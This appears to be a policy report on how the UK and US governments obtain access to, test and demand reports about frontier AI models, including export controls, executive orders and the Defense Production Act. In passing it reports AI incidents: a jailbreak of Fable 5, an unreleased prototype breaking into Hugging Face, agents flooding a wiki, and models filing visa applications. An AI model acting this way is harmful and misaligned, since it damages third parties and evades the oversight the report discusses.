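Parliament has not given UK AISI any right to test models, though ministers have considered doing so for some time. An undated paper from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, describes an earlier stage when the government was drafting a bill on the public safety risks of frontier AI. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including no statutory powers for model access, no mandatory incident reporting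 and no power to stop a release.

The closest thing to a remedy is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government tabled on 19 October 2026, a week after promising to "explore" stronger measures. Accounts of the amendment differ considerably. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, which secondary legislation and consultation would follow. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refused. Smith opposes the clause and objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine it.

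Even on Smith's reading, the power might not replace what the institute lost in September. It would apply to a developer as a critical supplier, for example because an energy company or data center used its model, and an unreleased model has no such customers yet. The later regulations could perhaps extend the power to models a supplier is about to release, but as described, it looks better suited to models already in use.

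Smith also fears that regulation will make American companies slower to offer their models in Britain. He cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The difference between the two figures is some evidence that stricter rules lead developers to delay or withhold models. But Britain had no power to demand models, so the 7% must have other causes, and ministers cannot tell from the comparison how much a testing power would add to it.

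### Developers outside the agreements

In late June, the Trump administration was still pressing Meta to submit its models for government review. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) called the company the lone holdout among major American developers. Meta did not object in principle, and Hale (2026) used its reply as a headline, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. SecureWorld had overlooked Meta when it wrote, after NIST announced the May agreements, that every major US developer now took part in testing before release.

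Meta seems more willing to make general promises than to hand over models. It joined the 2023 commitments and signed the White House's new safety pact in September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the pact calls for internal controls and independent audits. A company could keep every promise in the pact without giving CAISI a model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the pact "a start".

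No Chinese developer appears in either of NIST's announcements. The House of Commons business committee observes that American and Chinese companies, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights. Publishing the weights lets anyone download and run the model, and it cannot be undone.

CAISI can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone, as it did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Having the whole model may also give it a more complete picture than a restricted interface would. But it can only start once the weights are public, when a warning can help people prepare but can no longer prevent the release. An agreement to test before release would therefore be most valuable with developers of open-weight models, but the current agreements mostly don't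 cover them.

### The case for relying on consent, and its limits

As of 2026, no US statute requires a developer to let the government test an unreleased model. If the voluntary agreements ended, CAISI could test only models that were already public and whatever companies chose to send it, so there would usually be no government testing before release.

Agreements are also quicker to make than laws. CAISI added agreements with three of the world's largest AI developers within a month of Mythos becoming public, while Britain has discussed a frontier AI law for years without passing one. NIST wrote the new agreements to be flexible so that testers can respond when models change. A statute would have to describe in advance what companies must provide, and legislators probably wouldn't have thought to include early classifier data or half-finished safeguards.

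A company that expects help may also be more open than one that expects a fine. Anthropic gave testers internal security information and received a list of weaknesses to fix, a worthwhile exchange for a developer. Under a law with penalties, its lawyers might well have vetted each document before testers saw it. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because the public cannot compare what testers received with what the company withheld.

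The same freedom also creates the agreements' weaknesses. Neither of the original signatories had left by May 2026, so the risk of a sudden exit remains largely theoretical in the United States. A developer seems more likely to quietly supply less, which outsiders would find much harder to notice. It could provide the model later, withhold its most capable internal version or share less information about the safeguards, and the number of completed evaluations would still rise.

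The tested company can also veto the terms, but the government can still influence them. The Commerce Department renegotiated both of the 2024 agreements, and companies worried about harsher rules will concede a good deal. If the federal government lost interest in regulating AI, that worry would fade, and CAISI would have less to bargain with just when nobody else in government was checking.

CAISI is also in a weak position. It has no permanent basis in law, and SecureWorld reported that White House officials forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his past ties to Anthropic. Burns had given up his shares in the company to take the job. CAISI needs both the companies' consent and the White House's approval, so it will have difficulty publishing results that embarrass either.

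The most serious limit is that nobody has to act on a bad result. The business committee says that in Britain, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any response when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The same is true of CAISI. If its testers concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the company could release it the next day without breaching any duty that NIST has announced. To prevent this, officials would need some other power, and the one they used against Fable 5 in June took effect only after the model had been on sale for three days.

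## The 2026 US executive order on early model access and the October reporting instruction

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the US government cut off Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to give officials earlier access to such models. Under the order, developers can choose whether to share certain models with the government before release. In October, a White House task force told AI companies that they had to report incidents. No statute requires companies to comply with either measure, so compliance depends on what else the government might do to a company that refuses.

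### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up the arrangement: the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the homeland security secretary (acting through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency). They had to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others.

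The same officials had to design a voluntary framework together with developers. A developer would ask the government during a model's development whether it met the threshold. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The Federal Register text also calls for safeguards to protect confidentiality and intellectual property and to guard against insider threats while the government has the model.

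Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered one day would still be within the terms. The period ends when the model is released to partners, who may have it long before the public does. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that some press reports missed this, and that Trump set no limit on how long a model may then be restricted to partners. The threshold concerns only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

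Officials therefore get access to the model and perhaps some answers about it. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies could face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming results. Section 3 gives officials no right to training plans, incident records or facts about internal use.

The NSA director sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which already hold security clearances and take no money from developers, also assess the models, and that NIST publish the partner criteria. This seems a reasonable compromise, since publishing the whole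 benchmark would let developers train their models to score below the threshold.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers that other laws already give them. The export controls of 12 June went against the spirit of the order more than its wording.

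### The May draft and its 90-day window

In May the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on an earlier draft of the order, under which developers would have shared models with the government up to 90 days before release. The Information reported that Trump might sign it that Thursday, but he did not. The order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days. According to press coverage summarized by Just Security, the cut was critical to winning over skeptical companies.

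Accounts differ on whether the draft was mandatory. The Information, citing two people familiar with the matter, described it as a voluntary framework. Its report is better evidence than later descriptions of a mandatory review because it dates from the week of the briefing, though it relies on anonymous sources rather than the draft itself. Either way, reducing the window was a significant concession, because three months is a long time to hold back a model in this industry, even for a company that has formally agreed to wait.

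### The framework that nobody has published

The administration more or less met its deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials discussed it the next day with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News checked, and on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions this left open. The White House does not appear to have released it since.

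Even the companies may not have a copy of the framework. The White House shared a draft and the companies sent back changes, but by September the companies were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). If that is right, a company that officials accused of breaking the terms could not look them up. Axios' sources also said that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes a real-world incident. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model, had happened less than two months earlier.

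The government has good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability, but its reasons for also keeping the procedure secret are less clear. The procedure includes how long a review lasts, which agencies see the model and what happens if the company and the NSA disagree. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how many models the NSA has designated, or whether a developer that says it is cooperating has kept its agreement.

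### How the government restricted Anthropic's models in June

The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a tip from Amazon. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help attackers, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it.

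Officials checked the findings with the NSA, felt that they had "proof", and asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei asked on a call for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". The administration imposed the controls shortly after the call. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the administration had acted reluctantly, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

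Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter" on 12 June. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to the two models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

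Unlike the executive order, the letter rested on a statute, but Mayer Brown doubts that the statute reaches that far. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. The law firm accepted that the fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but knew of no precedent for restricting every foreigner in every country on those grounds. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos during their talks about the jailbreak.

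On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) reported that the government had lifted the controls by 2 July. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had meanwhile sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its statutory authority. The reversal probably left the court with little to decide, so the department's reading of the law remains largely untested.

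Outside experts objected to how the government had acted. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that officials can suspend a developer's flagship product with little warning, using criteria the public has never seen. Another critique, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

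### Whether the framework works as a licence

OpenAI's next release suggests how other developers understood the episode. Before launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. Officials asked for a limited launch, so OpenAI released the models only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

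OpenAI had thus held a finished product back from general release for 12 days because officials asked it to. Before the framework existed, the government had also learned what the models could do, when the company planned to launch them and who the first users would be.

Critics from both left and right call this licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The progressive Center for American Progress makes much the same case. *License to model* (2026), from the law firm HSF Kramer, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the threat of export controls backs the framework. According to The Next Web (2026), industry representatives told Politico that they were afraid even to press the White House for clarity, since lobbying too hard might invite retaliation.

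The counterargument is that no company is legally required to cooperate. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any law, and the order disclaims any power to license. Companies also have reasons other than fear to cooperate. Just Security argues that the leading companies gain from an arrangement that makes them partners of the state and excludes smaller rivals. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own paper on governing frontier AI, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

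On GPT-5.6, though, OpenAI sounded as if it was giving in to pressure. In a statement quoted by RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), it argued against making this sort of government process "the long-term default". The critics seem right about that summer's releases. Their case is weaker for the framework itself, since they have not seen its terms and the pressure on OpenAI came mainly from what had just happened to Anthropic.

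The arrangement is in some ways worse for companies than a licence. A licensing law would normally specify what a company must show, how long officials have to decide and where to appeal. In June and July, developers instead negotiated with a series of agencies that Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) described as "sometimes at odds". For this reason, an industry association quoted by The Next Web wanted a formal process.

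### The October reporting instruction

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in late September 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official. On 9 October, after Anthropic told them about its models' visa applications and other incidents, the leaders said that AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They also expected companies to cooperate with law enforcement and prevent a recurrence, and warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification.

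Curi and colleagues published the full statement, in which the four leaders cite no statute or regulation, mention no penalty, set no deadline in hours or days and name no office to receive reports. They also do not define an incident, although companies and governments had disagreed most about that definition that summer. A developer in OpenAI's position, with agents leaving thousands of messages on a small German wiki, would still have to guess whether the White House wanted a report.

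The closest thing to a legal basis is a reference to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading AI companies. This is most likely the accord that six of them signed on 29 September, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. A voluntary accord would be a weak basis for requiring even the six signatories to notify the government, and the task force addressed its instruction to all AI companies.

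At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the administration's task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Michael took on building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relayed a White House account that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

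A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. These were also voluntary (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

The tone had softened by a meeting on 12 November, where Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The group also discussed how banks, energy firms and other critical infrastructure providers could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. This account comes from *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software company's news page, also claims that officials urged agencies to limit, for at least 12 months, the liability of AI companies that report incidents. This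 is a weaker source, and Constantin mentions protection only for infrastructure providers.

Offering protection may well produce more reports than a threat with no stated penalty. The offer also suggests that the task force did not think it could order companies to report. On 30 November, seven weeks after the instruction, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that federal law still did not clearly require companies to report such incidents.

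### The threat of export controls

Michael also made the October threat of export controls, which gives these requests much of their force. He is now responsible for designing the reporting system, so developers are negotiating the terms of disclosure with him.

After June, developers have to take the threat of export controls seriously, but these controls are a clumsy way to obtain information. The June letter restricted who could use Anthropic's models and did not order the company to reveal anything. Officials could learn something indirectly, because a company applying for a licence has to answer questions about its product.

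The tool is also far too severe for most reporting failures. In June it cut off every customer of two models, including people using Mythos to find and repair security flaws. A government would hesitate to do that again over a company's two-week delay in reporting a false police tip. A letter sent openly as punishment would also be easier to challenge, since the department would have to explain how a late report made the model a danger in foreign hands. The threat is more credible when officials want to see or delay a model they consider dangerous in itself.

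### Whether a court would enforce either measure

According to Just Security, any attempt to turn the order into a compulsory permit system would fail quickly in court because Trump invoked no statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, holding that a president's power must come from Congress or the Constitution.

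The October instruction is weaker still, since it is a statement to the press by four officials. If a company ignored it, government lawyers would have to tell a judge which law the company had broken, and calling disclosure "a critical national security obligation" does not identify one.

Other laws apply in limited ways. It is a federal crime to knowingly lie to the government about something material, even in a voluntary report, but the same law generally does not punish silence when there is no duty to speak. Section 4 of the order tells the attorney general to prioritize enforcing hacking laws against people who use AI to break into computers, but these laws may not apply to a developer whose model acted on its own. Fischer and Presta point out that the main hacking statute requires proof of intentional access. A company could therefore find it legally safer to stay silent about an incident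 than to file a hurried report with mistakes in it.

Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If officials kept a model for longer than 30 days, the developer could not sue under the order, though trade secret law would still protect its confidential information.

The legal weakness has mattered less in practice than one might expect. An export-control letter takes effect at once, while a lawsuit can take months, and the June restriction lasted less than three weeks. A customer filed the lawsuit that Mayer Brown described. Anthropic had far more at stake, but it also had to keep working with the officials who had signed the letter.

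### Whether either measure would survive a change of president

A new president could revoke Executive Order 14409 on the first day in office, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110. The framework and the October instruction would be even easier to abandon, because the administration has published no rule that a successor would need to repeal. The Atlantic Council concludes that only legislation would bind the next administration.

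Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, if the government discloses the restriction and courts can review it. Congress had enacted neither proposal by early December.

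Early access might outlast the order. The testing agreements of 2024 survived the end of Executive Order 14110 because the companies and the new administration both wanted to keep them. Incident reporting is less likely to survive, since a company gains little by telling officials about an embarrassing failure unless it gets legal protection in return. The power behind the June letter is the most durable of the three, because Congress gave it to the Commerce Department in 2018. The next president will inherit it, along with the precedent of using it against an AI model.

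## The US reporting requirement under the Defense Production Act

The Commerce Department has an older power better suited to obtaining information than export controls. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to answer questions, and those that willfully refuse can face a fine or prison. The Biden administration used it to question AI developers in January 2024 and proposed that September to require quarterly reports from them. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order before the quarterly reports began but left section 705 in place.

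### What section 705 lets the government demand

Under the Act, the president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require companies to keep records and submit reports, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for enforcing or administering the Act, which expressly includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

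Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, uses it for industrial base surveys, which are mandatory questionnaires about a sector's suppliers, customers, staff, finances and research. In November 2026, for example, BIS and the Pentagon launched a survey of about 500 manufacturers to find out why qualifying 3D-printed parts for military use is slow and expensive, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). BIS had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994, according to Bullock's *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024).

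BIS's regulations for these surveys make it hard for a company to evade a question. A company that gives totals when BIS asked for specifics has not complied, and a confidentiality agreement with a customer does not excuse it from answering. BIS generally grants extensions of no more than two weeks. It may exempt a company that has no physical presence in the United States or has been in business for less than a year. The second exemption makes sense for a small parts supplier, but it could also cover a well-funded AI startup that trains a very large model in its first year.

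If a company doesn't answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it. Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives might take the prison term more seriously.

BIS must keep every answer confidential. It can publish or disclose an answer only if the under secretary who runs the bureau decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. This confidentiality should make companies more willing to share trade secrets, but it also leaves the public with no way to judge what the government learned.

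### The survey of January 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act to require reports from two groups. Companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models" had to report on training, model weights and red-teaming. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

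The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the learned numbers inside a model), worked across many kinds of task, and performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the developer had added safeguards to prevent such uses.

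On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS later called the survey a pilot. At least some companies evidently answered, because the bureau's later proposal would have excused companies from reporting again what they had already put in the survey. The answers remain confidential, so the public can't tell whether the companies disclosed anything that officials didn't already know from the voluntary commitments of 2023.

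A single survey also goes out of date quickly. By the summer of 2024, the training runs that developers had reported in January as planned would have finished or changed.

### The quarterly rule that BIS proposed

BIS announced a proposed reporting rule on 9 September 2024. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would help the government "keep pace with new developments in AI technology". The full text appeared two days later as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), and BIS invited comments until 11 October.

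Under the proposal, an American company, university or individual would have to notify BIS by email of either of two activities, including any planned for the next six months:

- a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second.

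Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and BIS planned to cover them in a separate survey.

The email would only start the process. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have to meet a series of deadlines.

| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify BIS of a training run or cluster | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
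| Answer BIS's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days after BIS points it out |
| Answer follow-up questions | 7 days, unless BIS grants an extension |
| Confirm that it has nothing new to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters after its last reportable activity |

The questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order, including the physical and digital security around training. BIS was particularly interested in red-team tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, copy itself, or make it easier to obtain biological weapons. The company would also have to describe what it had done to fix any problems.

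Under the proposal, BIS could also ask for any other information relevant to a model's safety and reliability, or to national security. That could have included incidents like those of 2026, although the proposal did not separately require developers to report incidents when they happened.

The reporting duty depended on training, so it would have covered a model a company never meant to release. This was an advantage over rules that apply only once a model is on the market. OpenAI's research prototype, which broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, would have fallen under the rule if its training exceeded the threshold.

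The proposed schedule did not ensure that BIS would learn of a training run before it ended. A company that planned a run well in advance would report it up to six months before it started, but one that decided on 20 April to start training in May could wait until 15 July, by which time a two-month run would be over. The proposal also set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large technology companies. It expected them to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule. Split equally among 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

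### What the compute thresholds would have caught

Engineers usually estimate the computation needed to train a model by multiplying its parameters by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Of the six operations, about two go to running the model on the token and four to working out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would therefore take:

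6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This is 20% above the threshold, so the developer would have had to report it. Trained on 16 trillion tokens, the same model would have taken 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold.

The result also depends on how a developer counts operations. Training consists largely of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and a note in BIS's proposed rule counts each such step as two operations, as the usual estimate does. A developer that counted each step as one would arrive at 6 × 10^25 and conclude that it had nothing to report.

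The model's design makes an even larger difference. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and engineers count only those when they estimate computation. If the model above used 100 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the threshold.

The cluster threshold is fairly consistent with the model threshold. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would train the trillion-parameter model in 1.2 million seconds, or just under 14 days. Clusters don't reach their theoretical maximum in practice, and at 40% of that speed training would take about five weeks. Cluster reports would also have given officials a second source of information. If a company reported enough hardware to train a frontier model but no large training runs, BIS would have had reason to ask why.

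Computation is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of it, and a specialized model can be dangerous while staying far below 10^26 operations. But a company can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. This avoids much of the circular problem that unreleased models pose for regulators. BIS noted that in 2024 the threshold exceeded the computation used to train all or virtually all models then in use, so the rule mainly targeted the next generation. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update the figures as technology changed.

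### The dispute over the Act's reach

Critics accepted that BIS could survey manufacturers about their supply chains, but they objected to using the same power to collect safety-test results on commercial AI models every quarter, with no end date.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, makes the most detailed case. Mehra concedes that section 705 is broadly worded but stresses that the information must serve "the enforcement or administration" of the Act. In Mehra's reading, the Act exists to secure the goods and services the country needs for its defense. Past presidents used it for minerals, weapons parts and, during the pandemic, ventilators and vaccines. AI was not in short supply, and Biden's order also addressed discrimination, lost jobs and competition. Mehra concludes that the reports would mostly have helped officials design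 future regulation.

Several court decisions support this kind of argument. In *Youngstown*, the steel mills case, the Supreme Court refused to accept a president's own view of his powers. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court required a clear connection between an executive order and the purposes of the statute behind it. Mehra also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a law that does not clearly grant it.

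This last argument seems the weakest. Mehra doesn't estimate the cost, and BIS's figure of 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry comes to $2.5 million even at $500 an hour. BIS may well have underestimated the work, but the cost would be large only if its estimate were far too low. The rule also did not require anyone to wait for approval before training or releasing a model.

Industry objections were milder than the political ones. Anthropic asked BIS to collect reports twice a year instead of quarterly, allow more time for answers, adjust some definitions and store the material securely. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. Neither company opposed mandatory reporting in principle. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected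 to the requirement itself, arguing that the government should not use an emergency law outside emergencies for purposes unrelated to defense production.

Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, considered the rule lawful. Although BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-time studies, the Act does not require a survey to end. Congress has also widened the definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Bullock adds that presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying natural gas to California in the energy crisis of 2000–2001. However, an order to deliver gas is weak evidence of how much information the government may collect.

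The wording helps the government more. Section 705 mentions "reports" and "the keeping of such records", which suggests more than a single questionnaire. BIS had also prepared its defense carefully, arguing that weapons makers and security firms were starting to build AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether American models would be available, reliable and safe from theft. BIS added that the government needed to prepare the defense industry for enemies who used such models.

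Questions about hardware and the security of model weights fit this reasoning well. A test of whether a commercial chatbot can copy itself is harder to describe as a study of industrial capacity, though BIS could say it was preparing for attacks. The open-ended power to ask about other risks was probably the part most vulnerable to legal challenge. Bullock praised the rule as "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models", which is close to what Mehra accused the government of attempting. A court would probably have upheld the January survey, but the outcome for permanent quarterly reports is harder to predict.

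Bullock thought a court was unlikely to hear the question. A challenge would probably have to come from a company covered by the rule, and the leading developers had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. It would have been awkward for them to oppose in court what they had publicly agreed to do.

The two sides partly agree. Even Mehra, a leading critic, thought courts would probably defer to President Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries. Mehra therefore accepted that the government could compel some information about AI, provided the order focused on specific threats to national defense.

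### How the programme ended, and what remains of the power

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, BIS had not finalized the quarterly reporting rule, and it does not appear to have done so since. No court had ruled on the reporting duty. The duty ended because the new president did not want it. Bullock had predicted that the requirements would last unless a new president opposed them.

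The federal government ended up with one round of survey answers from early 2024. If the rule had taken effect in early 2025, seven quarterly reporting dates would have passed by December 2026.

The revocation removed the instruction to question AI developers, but BIS still has the power to do so. That power comes from the Act itself and from a 2012 order that delegates it to the Commerce Department. BIS could therefore send AI companies a new survey without waiting for Congress, as it has just done with makers of 3D-printed parts. In 2024 it prepared such a survey in less than three months.

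This makes it puzzling that the administration did not invoke section 705 for either Executive Order 14409 or the October reporting instruction. Republicans had attacked Biden's use of the power for much of 2024, which may have made using it politically awkward. However, the Pentagon was willing to threaten a company with another part of the Act in a dispute over contract terms.

The power also has an expiry date, because Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically. It has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Recent renewals have been short. The Act lapsed in October 2025, and in November Congress extended it to 30 January 2026. A defense bill in December 2025 extended it again to 30 September 2026, according to CRS's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

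The latest extension, in a stopgap spending act that became law on 2 September, lasts only until 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). CRS's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few sections of the Act that never expire, and section 705 is not among them. A standing duty based on section 705 would therefore have had gaps. For instance, quarterly notices would have been due on 15 October 2025, during the lapse, when BIS had no clear authority to enforce them.

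In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. The bill would raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, still a trivial sum for a frontier developer, and would prevent the president from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information. As of August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The House bill would not settle whether the Act's power to require information covers continuing reports on AI.

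### Emergency economic powers and cloud customers

The Biden administration also tried to get information from cloud companies, which rent out computing power, under another emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets the president regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a serious threat from abroad. He can also require anyone involved to keep records of those transactions and report on them under oath. The penalties are much heavier than under section 705, with criminal fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years.

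In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. This would have filled a gap in section 705 reporting, which covered only people and organizations in the United States. Under section 705 alone, a Chinese developer that rented an American cluster would not have had to report its training run, and the cluster's owner would have reported the hardware without necessarily naming its customers.

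BIS had not finalized this rule either when Biden left office, and it appears to have gone no further. The duty to report foreign training runs lost its basis when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. A future administration could revive the identity checks more easily, because they rest on an order that Trump himself signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. That administration would have difficulty using the law behind those checks to question American developers about their own safety tests, since the law requires a foreign threat and a transaction with a foreign interest.

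## Information requests under the EU AI Act

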